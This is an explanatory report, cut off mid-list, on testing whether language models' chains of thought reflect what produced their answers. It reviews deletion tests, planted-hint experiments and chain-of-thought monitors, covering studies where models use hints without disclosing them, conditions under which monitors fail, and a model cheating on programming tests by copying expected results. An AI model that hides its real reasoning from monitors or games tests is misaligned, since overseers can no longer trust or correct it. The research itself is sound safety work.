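# Matching problem difficulty to the model in chain-of-thought faithfulness tests, and the statistical power of those tests

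## What faithfulness tests do, and why they fail on easy problems

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it is prompted to work through a question first, or has been trained to do so unprompted, it writes out steps before it answers. These steps are its *chain of thought*. Writing them makes the model more accurate on many kinds of problem, including long arithmetic. The chain of thought also reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Safety researchers would like to use it as one, because a reader could then catch a model that was planning something harmful or relying on something it should ignore.

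*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Training a language model does not guarantee it, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that there is no specific reason why the reported reasoning must match the real process. A model could compute an answer within the layers of its network and then write a plausible derivation, much as a pupil who has copied a result fills in the working afterwards.

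*Monitorability* is a less demanding property. It is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a planted cue influenced it. A chain of thought may make this prediction possible even if it leaves out most of the computation. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues for this standard on the grounds that a complete account of every step is a very demanding requirement and most safety analyses may not need it. METR prefers to think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning.

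In this report, an *item* is one problem in a test, and a *run* is one sampled attempt at it. For a given model and item, p0 is the probability of a correct answer when the model must answer immediately, and p1 is the probability after it has written a chain of thought. The difference, p1 − p0, is the *reasoning gain*.

### Two test designs

Nobody can yet read a model's real reasoning from its network and compare it with the written chain of thought, so researchers test faithfulness through the model's behavior. In one design, the experimenter lets the model reason, then deletes, shortens or corrupts the text and has the model answer from what is left. If the answer changes, it depended at least partly on the text. If the answer stays the same, researchers usually infer that the text was *post hoc*, written after the conclusion was already settled.

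The other design plants a *hint*, a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer, and checks whether the model acknowledges using it in its chain of thought. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose (A) more often, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with some correct hints and some wrong ones. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later got 74.8% for R1, with more explicit hints and a looser criterion for acknowledgement.

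### Lanham and colleagues: truncation, mistakes and dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the disturbing design its standard form in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and drew 100 chains of thought for every question. For the *early answering* test, they cut each chain after every sentence, down to an empty chain, and recorded how often the model still gave the answer it had reached with the whole chain. For the *adding mistakes* test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there.

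A third test checked whether the extra tokens help only by giving the model more time to compute, regardless of the words in them. The team replaced the chain with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. A fourth checked whether the wording carries a code that human readers miss. The team paraphrased the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same. All four tests are still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them in arguing that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer available resources.

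The early answering test is scored by the area over the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes however much of the reasoning the experimenter removes. A higher score counts as more faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that scores varied widely between tasks. The last column is calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early-answering score | Most answers that full deletion could change (%) |
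|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 100 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 100 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 61 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 63 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 78 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 34 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 22 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 8 |

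The last column follows from a simple fact. Each question has one correct option, so if the answers with and without reasoning differ, at least one of them is wrong. Hence

change rate ≤ (1 − p0) + (1 − p1),

with p0 and p1 here averaged over the task. On ARC Easy that comes to 4% + 4% = 8%. Even if the model had consulted every word it wrote, deleting the chain could not have changed more than about one answer in twelve, and the task was bound to come out near the bottom.

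Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the score was only weakly related to the reasoning gain. LogiQA gained one percentage point from reasoning but still had the second-highest score. Across the eight tasks, the score tends to be lower where accuracy without reasoning is higher (a Spearman rank correlation of −0.92, against 0.35 for the reasoning gain). Eight tasks and one model are limited evidence, but the ceiling would produce this pattern. Low accuracy also explains LogiQA's high score, because a model that is right 42% of the time has an unstable answer that almost any change to the prompt can alter.

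### The 13-billion-parameter model

The team then asked whether a model of a different size would reason more faithfully on the tasks where theirs did badly. To save computing, they used the *same-answer measure*, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They counted a high share as unfaithful.

On six of the eight tasks, the most faithful model by this measure had 13 billion parameters. Both smaller models and larger ones, up to 175 billion, changed their answers less often. On sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, where the experimenters could set the difficulty, answers with and without the reasoning agreed more often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a large model may already be able to predict the answer confidently without the reasoning, while a small one may not be capable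 enough to benefit from it. They still described the result as one about faithfulness, and suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations matter.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of openly available models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 plus the larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). The Pythia models gave a similar V-shaped curve, but with its low point at 1 billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, measured unfaithfulness increased from the smallest model upwards.

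The left arm of the V turned out to have a dull cause. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 100% of ARC Easy questions, and it was right on 22.8% of them, which is about what guessing achieves with four options. It was picking a favourite letter. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the same-answer measure by a second quantity:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N,

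where U is the share of questions with the same answer in both conditions, and N is the share on which the model, answering at once, picks the same *letter* again after a shuffle of the options. A model with a favourite letter has U and N both near 1 and so scores about 1. A capable model follows the content of an option to its new place, and with four options its letter stays put only about a quarter of the time. If its U is 0.92, its normalised score is about 0.92 / 0.25 ≈ 3.7.

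With this correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, but accuracy now accounted for most of the variation in the measure (R² = 0.740, up from 0.025 before normalisation). Part of this link is built in, because N falls as models get better at the task. But Bentham and colleagues also ran a version without division, in which they showed the options in different orders with and without reasoning, and the link was even stronger (R² = 0.862). In that version, the three Llama 2 models answered 71%, 79% and 91% of ARC Easy questions correctly with reasoning, and their "unfaithfulness" scores were close to those accuracies, at 67%, 75% and 89%. Bentham and colleagues advise caution about using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness at all.

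### One sum, two models

One item in the addition test is 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34. The chain of thought adds the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then adds those to get 492. Suppose a weak model's accuracy on this item is p0 = 0.05 without the chain of thought and p1 = 0.90 with it, while a strong model has p0 = 0.95 and p1 = 0.98 (invented figures). Both models write the same correct steps and answer 492. The experimenter then deletes the steps and has each model answer at once, and both answer 492 again. How much evidence is this against the faithfulness of each model's written reasoning?

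| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 492 after deletion, if the model had been using its written subtotals | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of 492 after deletion, if the answer was fixed before the first step | about 1 | about 1 |
| Ratio of the two | 20 | 1.05 |

For the weak model, an unchanged answer is twenty times as likely if the model didn't use the written steps as if it did, so suspicion is reasonable. For the strong model the ratio is close to 1, so an unchanged answer is little evidence either way. The strong model may have reached its original answer by adding the subtotals it wrote, even though it can also solve the problem when they are removed.

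Corrupting a step is a little more informative on easy problems. Changing 181 to 171 makes the remaining steps lead to 482 instead of 492. If the strong model now answers 482, the text influenced its answer. If it answers 492, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the error. So a changed answer is evidence that the model used the text at any level of difficulty, sampling noise aside, but an unchanged answer isn't very informative unless p0 is low.

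Written steps can be true even when the model settled on its answer beforehand, and Lanham and colleagues note that such post hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Someone who knows a multiplication table by heart can still explain correctly why 7 × 8 is 56. Deletion tests measure whether the model *needed* the text on that occasion. This matters for oversight in its own right, because when a model can only do a computation in writing, it has to write the steps where a monitor can see them.

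Easy problems also weaken hint tests. If the model already knows the answer, a wrong hint will seldom change it, which leaves few influenced runs to score, and a correct hint has no visible effect on the answer. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in under 2%. R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had helpful hints, a sign that the hints mattered even though it rarely acknowledged them.

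Following a hint is also an easy task. A model can copy "(A)" from the prompt without any written reasoning, so Chen and colleagues limited their pessimism about catching rare, catastrophic behaviour to settings like theirs, where the task does not require a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. One of its measures takes chains that the hint test marked unfaithful, replaces each with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. But the hint is still in the prompt, and a model can often reach the hinted answer without a chain, so an unchanged answer is as ambiguous as the strong model's 492.

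### Deleting one step at a time

More recent deletion tests remove single sentences and use much stronger models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 such models on up to six tasks. They removed each sentence of a chain separately and called the share of removals that changed the answer *necessity*. They also showed the model each sentence by itself and called the share that recovered the answer *sufficiency*. Their score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). On SST-2, where the model has to label a film review positive or negative, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, for a score of zero. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.87. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models produce "decorative" reasoning, meaning text that looks like computation but is only ornamental.

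The prompt that gives the model a single sentence of its reasoning also includes the review. One review reads "very, very slow", and a competent model will call that negative with any sentence of reasoning or none. A sufficiency of 98% on reviews like this is therefore close to a measurement of p0.

Basu and Chakraborty measured accuracy without reasoning, which many such studies omit. They told the models to answer directly on 100 examples per pair of model and task. They sorted 22 pairs by whether reasoning added more than 20 percentage points of accuracy and whether necessity exceeded 20%. Seven pairs met both criteria ("genuine"). In six, reasoning helped but single steps did not matter ("scaffolding"). The nine that met neither are the decorative pairs. In no pair did single steps matter when reasoning did not improve accuracy by more than 20 points.

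By definition, then, the decorative pairs are those in which the model does about as well without a chain of thought. One example is DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews, with a gain of −1 point and a necessity of 11%. These pairs are like the earlier example of the strong model doing a sum. The low necessity shows that the model did not need the steps, but not whether the steps described what it did. The 22 pairs are only about half of those for which the paper gives step scores. The direct accuracies are also averages over a task, so they cannot identify the individual items on which a deletion would have been informative.

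Basu and Chakraborty anticipate part of this objection, that the model may have several routes to the answer, so losing one step does no harm. They reply that with k independent routes, necessity should be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd thousand routes to a verdict on a film review. The bound is correct, but it doesn't follow that such a low necessity requires a thousand routes. If two routes are each sufficient, removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity is already zero. One of the two can be the model's ability to answer directly from the review, which deleting steps doesn't affect.

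The scaffolding pairs should be more informative because their p0 is low. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy rose from 2% to 96% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but removing a step changed its answer only 1% of the time. This may be because chains of thought usually state the answer near the end, as Lanham and colleagues noted of their own model, so removing an earlier sentence leaves the answer in place. It is harder to explain why a single sentence of reasoning recovered Kimi's answer 91% of the time, when the model supposedly solves only 2% of these problems unaided.

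The 2% itself is doubtful. On film reviews, Kimi's direct accuracy was 3% in the main comparison and 0% in a follow-up with three different prompt formats. A model that guessed blindly would be right about half the time, provided it gave a label, so scores this low suggest that the answers were missing or that the software could not read them. In that case, the true p0 is unknown, and so is the reasoning gain. Basu and Chakraborty instead take the scores as proof that the model cannot answer without reasoning. A parsing fault can change the results greatly. In their own records, an early version of their answer parser put Claude Opus at 27% accuracy and 73% necessity on a news-classification task, and the corrected version put it at 86% and 3.5%.

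## Which problems count as needing reasoning

A deletion test works best on an item that the model usually fails without its written steps and usually solves with them. Otherwise an unchanged answer reveals little, like the strong model's 492, or the answers are too unstable for a change to mean much, as on LogiQA. The *usable window* of a model is the set of items that avoid both problems:

p0 < low cut, and p1 > high cut.

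The same arithmetic problem can fall inside a weak model's window and outside a strong model's. The experimenter chooses the window's cutoffs, and some researchers use a different method to decide which problems need reasoning.

### Three definitions that disagree

The simplest definition uses the reasoning gain alone. Basu and Chakraborty looked for a gain of more than 20 percentage points. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) defines the necessity of a chain of thought as p1 − p0, with no threshold.

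In its August 2025 study of hints, METR counted a hint as requiring reasoning if the model had at most a 1% chance of decoding it immediately. METR kept only the hints that the model could decode with reasoning in at least 95 of 100 trials.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) requires p0 to be below 0.01 and sets no separate threshold for p1. But it also requires the influence under test to raise the rate of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points, which is possible only if p1 is above 0.08.

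Requiring a minimum gain, p1 − p0, is a weak substitute for setting separate thresholds on p0 and p1. A gain above g guarantees only that p0 is below 1 − g and p1 is above g. With a 20-point threshold, p0 could be 0.79 or p1 could be 0.21. The threshold would have to be 99 points to guarantee that p0 is below 0.01.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models about sentences such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced", with clauses nested up to six deep. Some sentences were plausible, and others had the same grammar but absurd content. The hard questions were about what led to a character's action or what followed from its involvement. On hard questions about the most complex plausible sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 18.0% right in its standard mode and 58.8% with extended thinking. On easy questions about the most complex implausible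 sentences, its score rose from 43.0% to 91.9%. The table lists these results alongside two invented items.

| | p0 (%) | p1 (%) | Gain above 20 points? | p0 at most 1%, p1 at least 95%? | p0 below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, hard questions, plausible | 18.0 | 58.8 | yes | no | no |
| Claude, easy questions, implausible | 43.0 | 91.9 | yes | no | no |
| Invented item A | 0.5 | 15 | no | no | yes |
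| Invented item B | 0.5 | 97 | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose every hard question had Claude's average accuracies. Two complete runs on the same question would then both be right only 0.588² ≈ 35% of the time, even with nothing deleted and no hint planted. If p1 were 0.95, both would be right 90% of the time. The ratio from the addition example is about 1/p0, so an unchanged correct answer would favour "the model did not use its steps" by 5.6 to 1 on the hard questions and 2.3 to 1 on the easy ones. If p0 were 1%, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

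Some questions may be usable despite these averages. An accuracy of 18% could mean that Claude has an 18% chance on every question, or that it always solves 18% of the questions and never solves the others. In the second case, many of the others could be in the window. Madhusudan and colleagues ran the standard mode ten times per question but the thinking mode only once, and one run is too few to estimate p1 for a single question.

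A gain is a fair description of how much reasoning helps, but a deletion test needs both cuts. Bürger and colleagues score only runs that reach the target answer and draw thousands of runs per item, so a low p1 mostly adds computing time.

A cut of 1% is hard to meet with multiple-choice questions, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. METR therefore used questions with whole-number answers and no options. Bürger and colleagues used tasks with 10, 14 and 48 possible answers, where blind guessing would succeed 10%, 7% and 2% of the time. These rates are all still above their cut, so the items that pass are ones where the model is biased toward a wrong answer when it answers immediately. Such items help rule out that the model already knew the answer, but they may not be typical of hard problems in general.

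A hint test involves two problems, the question and the hint. The window applies to the hint, and concerns whether the model can work out what the hint points to without writing anything. The question has to be one where the model's answer shows whether the hint influenced it. METR picked questions that its models could not solve, so a right answer would be evidence of the hint's influence. Dhoot and colleagues picked questions that their models could solve and planted wrong hints, so the evidence would be a switch to the wrong answer.

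### The argument that hard reasoning must show

Why should it matter to a monitor whether a model needs its chain of thought? Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish two roles that the text can play. In one, the text is a post hoc rationalisation, so nothing forces the true reason to appear. In the other, the text is part of the computation. Set out step by step, their argument is this:

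1. A model computes each token in one *forward pass* through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of steps it can do one after another in a pass is limited.
2. Some tasks need more consecutive steps than that.
3. The model can carry out a longer calculation only by writing intermediate results and reading them back.
4. So when a model succeeds at such a task, its intermediate results are in the text.
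5. The text is in ordinary language that a reader can follow.
6. The behaviour that the monitor is looking for is itself a task of this kind.

If all of this holds, the monitor can see the behaviour in the chain of thought.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the first four steps a formal basis. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something interpretable, such as written text. The paper calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

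The bound depends on the architecture. Most language models write one token after another, but *DiffusionGemma* refines a whole block of text over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if a reader cannot interpret what passes from one round to the next, and 1.1 times if a reader can. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a related measure and predicts that it will grow slowly as developers enlarge standard models, but could jump sharply if models begin to reason in internal vectors instead of words.

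These bounds limit what a model could possibly do without writing out its reasoning. A trained model may fail at tasks far below that limit, so the bounds can't replace a measurement of p0.

The fifth step is a separate assumption because a model could write its intermediate results in a form that nobody can read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats necessity, readability and a match between the text and the computation as separate conditions for monitoring, each of which can fail. The sixth step became the most contested, but the first experiments were designed so that it held.

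### Hints that take work to decode

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument on Gemini models with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one condition, they put a wrong answer in a metadata tag beside the question. In another, the model had to compute the wrong answer from a rule. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce one such rule as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from A as 0. X is therefore 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

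Emmons and colleagues inspected the outputs by hand and judged that the models could not reliably decode such a rule without writing it out. The models followed the simple hint well above the baseline rate and often concealed doing so. They followed the complex hint at close to the baseline rate, and when they did, they often showed the calculation.

This fits the argument, but a model may also ignore a complex hint because decoding it takes extra work. If few runs follow the hint, the model has few opportunities to conceal that it used the hint, however often it would do so if it followed the hint more.

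METR dealt with this problem by getting the models it tested to use the hints. Without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time and worked on the original question. METR wrote what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to change that. It then kept only hints that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time and that Qwen 3 235B, the third model, used 60 to 70% of the time.

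METR also replaced the questions. Anthropic's earlier version of the test attributed a correct answer to the hint if the model had got the same question wrong without it. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model missed the first time, it got 16 right the second time. METR therefore collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and tested each model only on the problems it had failed in all ten attempts.

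METR's 131 hints ranged from bare answers to small puzzles. In one puzzle, a note in a code repository gives the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR classed all three hints it reused from Anthropic as trivial, meaning that every model could decode them immediately with at least 99% confidence. These hints, for which Anthropic had reported low faithfulness, were therefore too easy to fall within the usable range of difficulty.

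The results depend on what counts as faithful. METR's strict definition requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the hint, while the relaxed one only requires it to show every major step of decoding the hint. Suppose the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This chain of thought is faithful only under the relaxed definition.

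The models were almost always faithful by the relaxed definition but not reliably faithful by the strict one, even on complex hints. METR examined 21,272 runs with hints that the models could not use without reasoning, and found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. So the need for reasoning led the models to write out the calculation, as steps 3 and 4 predict, but did not lead them to reliably disclose where it came from.

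Even the three exceptions are uncertain. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), so the model may have solved a few of these problems itself. METR acknowledges that its labels could be wrong in these cases.

Relaxed faithfulness was above 97% for hints that the model had up to a 70% chance of decoding immediately, so a 1% cutoff may be much stricter than necessary for this kind of test. In deletion tests, however, an unchanged answer becomes steadily weaker evidence as p0 rises.

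METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain of thought but not the hint, and asked whether the solver had used a hint. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs in which the solver had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. It also caught about 99% of the runs with the easiest hints, which required no reasoning, so monitoring can evidently succeed outside the window.

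The comparison made hint use easier to detect than it would be in practice. Runs with hints used problems too hard for the solver, while runs without hints used problems it could solve, so a chain that reached the right number without a working solution already suggested that the model had used a hint. The prompt that made the models use the hints also removed most of the reason to hide them. METR describes the use of hints as a "rather strained" analogy for dangerous behaviour.

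### The replication on eleven models

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment of Emmons and colleagues on eleven models from six families, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model they used 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four runs with reasoning. Without this filter, a model might follow a hint only because it could not solve the question. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints but had almost no effect on how often it followed simple ones.

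Their main measure is how often a model follows the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it picks the same option with no hint. For simple hints, this was positive for every model, ranging from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models, and 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3.5-122B was the clear exception at 0.17. It was tested with a different kind of complex hint, in which the result of a calculation gives a position in a second list, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others. This experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the hint.

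The results for Opus 4.8 are more informative than those for the models that stopped following complex hints. Opus 4.8 still followed these hints at a high rate and disclosed them almost every time. Dhoot and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the other models were unable to decode the hints or reluctant to act on them.

They then tried five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty, and measured how well each model could decode each kind with and without reasoning. The hints that needed reasoning differed greatly from model to model. With reasoning, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint, so p1 was close to 1 and the gain was about 1 − p0. The hints with a large gain were therefore mostly the same as those with a low p0, which was not true of Claude's nested sentences.

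Dhoot and colleagues found that models mostly wrote out calculations they could have done without writing. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it stayed at or below 0.30 for every combination of model and kind of hint, including those where reasoning was unnecessary. There was also no correlation between the necessity of reasoning and how often models wrote out the decoding. These results differ from what the argument of Emmons and colleagues might suggest, which is concealment wherever a model can decode the hint without writing out its reasoning.

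A concealment rate of 0.30 isn't negligible, and simple hints produced a higher rate than that in GPT-5.5, although neither kind of hint required written reasoning in these cases. The scoring may explain part of the difference. The judge model checked whether the chain referred to the planted answer for simple hints, and whether it carried out the calculation for complex ones. A model that does the calculation without saying why would pass the complex test, like the dreamer in METR's example.

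Dhoot and colleagues suspect that models write things out from a habit formed in training, and that different training could remove it. A small experiment of theirs supports this. They tested versions of one model, OLMo-3, from successive stages of its training, asking each version 100 questions with simple hints, 20 times per question. After training on example answers, the model concealed the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint, corrected for chance. This rose to 57% after the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. If a model doesn't need to write a calculation down, how openly it reports its reasoning can depend on how the developer trained it.

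### Necessary for the answer, or for the influence

In all these experiments, decoding the hint is the difficult part. An influence in real use may be much simpler than the problem around it. A doctor may need a page of notes to reach a diagnosis, and yet the patient's age may have tilted the judgement at a glance. Bürger and colleagues object on these grounds to dividing tasks into those that need reasoning and those that do not. They propose four levels, each stricter than the one before:

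- **Level 0:** The model may not need the chain of thought at all. It could make the diagnosis at once and justify it afterwards.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the chain to reach the answer, but not necessarily to take account of the influence. It may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then factor in the patient's age in a single forward pass.
- **Level 2:** The influence cannot act separately from the necessary reasoning. Age might slightly bias many steps of the diagnosis, for example.
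- **Level 3.m:** Taking account of the influence requires at least m forward passes in a row devoted mainly to it. The model has to reason at length about the patient's age in particular.

Applying the usable window to the question guarantees only Level 1. In the experiments with complex hints, the window applies to the hint itself, so Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues were very likely working at Level 3.m.

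To look for failures at Level 1, Bürger and colleagues needed a score for how often a chain of thought mentions an influence, compared with how often the influence must have been at work. Take one patient and one attribute, such as sex. Let a be the rate at which the model, with reasoning, gives the correct diagnosis when the prompt includes the attribute, and b the rate when the experimenter has deleted it. The total effect is a − b. Then

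R = (a − b) / a

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction, and use it to ask how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without some exposure. Let s be the share of correct answers whose chain of thought actually uses the attribute in its reasoning. The score is

M = min(1, s / R).

With a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, the total effect is 0.10 and R is 0.20, so the patient's sex influenced at least one in five correct answers. If sex is part of the reasoning in only 2% of the correct chains, M is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. An M below 1 means that the influence appears in the text too rarely, even by this conservative count.

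M0 is the score on all items with a total effect above 0.08, a threshold that limits sampling noise. M1 also requires p0 to be below 0.01. A low M1 can't come from the model justifying an answer it already had, because the model was very unlikely to give that answer without reasoning.

R is the minimum share of answers that an attribute influences, because the attribute can also influence answers that would have been correct without it. Suppose a model always relies on one laboratory value and is always right, but would still be right half the time without it. R is then 0.5, although the value influenced every answer. Because R can understate influence in this way, failures are harder to find, and any that are found are more convincing.

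### The thyroid experiment

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient description with 22 attributes, including lab values and yes-or-no items of medical history. Bürger and colleagues deleted one attribute at a time and drew up to 2,000 chains of thought per patient and condition, in two batches. A judge model then decided whether each chain used the attribute in its reasoning rather than just repeating it from the description. The judge agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on this task.

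The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and a "query on thyroxine" entry, which records whether the patient's use of that hormone is in question, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason, and M1 was close to zero for both. In a second medical task, with 48 possible diseases, M1 was also well below 1 for the patient's age and sex.

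Ordinary hint questions served as a check. On these, Qwen3-8B's M0 was below 1, and its M1 was undefined because the model did not need reasoning to follow a hint. Two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, sometimes gave the hinted answer with reasoning but not without it, and M1 was below 1 in those cases. So even with simple hints, some of the concealment can't be rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

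It is debatable how much of this a chain of thought should mention. Bürger and colleagues assume that an attribute with a sizeable and systematic effect is one of the key factors behind an answer, but acknowledge that it might only change the answer in close cases. The thyroxine entry gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because in their sample prompts it reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use", which carries little medical information.

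To guard against quirks of wording, they count an attribute only if more than five patients with the same diagnosis qualify. But a fixed script writes the descriptions, so a model that reacts to the form of that sentence would react the same way each time. The result for sex is harder to dismiss. Someone checking a diagnostic system for bias would want to know that sex affected its answers, even if only in close cases.

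The score also has no penalty for mentioning too much. A model that listed every attribute as a reason would get a perfect M1.

### Does the influence pass through the text?

Level 1 does not rule out that the model reasons through the laboratory values and then adds the effect of the patient's sex in one final step. If so, the written reasoning would play no part in that effect. Bürger and colleagues tested this with a *direct-effect* check on the two thyroid attributes.

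The researchers took a chain of thought the model had written without the attribute in its prompt. They interrupted it at 20 evenly spaced points, made the model answer at each one, and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. Then they added the attribute to the prompt, kept the chain up to that point unchanged, including the network's stored internal states, and had the model compute its answer in a single forward pass. If the model could add the attribute's influence at the end, the probability of the correct diagnosis should rise by about as much as the total effect.

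It rose by only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. When they kept the words of the chain but let the model recompute its internal states with the attribute visible, the figures were about 8% and 22%. Most of the influence therefore seems to work by changing the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or above.

The check covers only 13 patients for one attribute and 14 for the other, all with the same diagnosis. It also intervenes after the model has settled on an answer, when a single late pass may not be enough to overturn a page of reasoning that supports a different answer. A small direct effect shows that the influence did not enter at the end, but it could still have entered through one or two silent steps in the middle of the reasoning, which the definition of Level 2 allows.

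*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports a similar pattern in hint tests, where an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought. Both results are compatible with the view that the text helps produce the answer, but that doesn't help a monitor tell whether the patient's sex mattered.

A likely reason the model doesn't mention the attribute is that writing it down wouldn't help it reach an answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that a chain of thought mentions things to supply intermediate results that the model can't get from the prompt in one forward pass. The patient's sex is already in the prompt, so the model can use it in every forward pass without restating it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different reference ranges to men and women without comment, as a doctor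 might. They also consider that the attribute may slightly bias each step, or that the model may reason about it internally and leave that reasoning out of the chain of thought. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### The reply left to Emmons and colleagues

The thyroid result refutes the broad claim that a chain of thought becomes monitorable whenever the model needs it to reach the answer. It does not refute the narrower claim supported by the first four steps of the argument, which concern only computations too long for the model to do without writing them out. The sixth step, that the behaviour of interest is itself such a computation, fails in the thyroid case because reading "male" in a prompt and leaning slightly towards one diagnosis does not take a long computation.

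Bürger and colleagues accept this much. They hypothesise that the chain of thought will become monitorable at Level 3.m, for a large enough m, if developers have not trained the model against a monitor and the model neither controls its chain of thought well nor reasons illegibly. The experiments with complex hints support this hypothesis. But no one has measured how large m must be for any behaviour, and their framework covers only the levels below that point.

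It is also unclear which level dangerous behaviour belongs to. One example is a model that cheats on a programming task. If it cheats by copying the expected test results into the program, it may need long reasoning to discover that it can't do the task honestly but none to plan the cheat, which makes the cheat Level 1. If the cheat is itself an elaborate piece of code, planning it may be Level 3.m. METR expects much of the most serious misbehaviour to be complex enough to show in the chain of thought, but expects simple influences, such as a job applicant's membership of a protected group, to be easy to miss.

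## Measuring accuracy without reasoning, and how it differs between models

Whether an item is in a model's usable window depends on both p0 and p1. To measure p1, an experimenter lets the model reason and counts how often it is right. p0 is harder to measure because the experimenter has to stop the model from writing steps it would normally write, and every way of doing so can distort the result.

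Take the item "What is 4,657 times 3,286?", whose answer is 15,302,902. A measurement of p0 can combine up to four steps:

1. Switch reasoning off. Many models have a setting for this. With some others, the experimenter can put an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so that the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.
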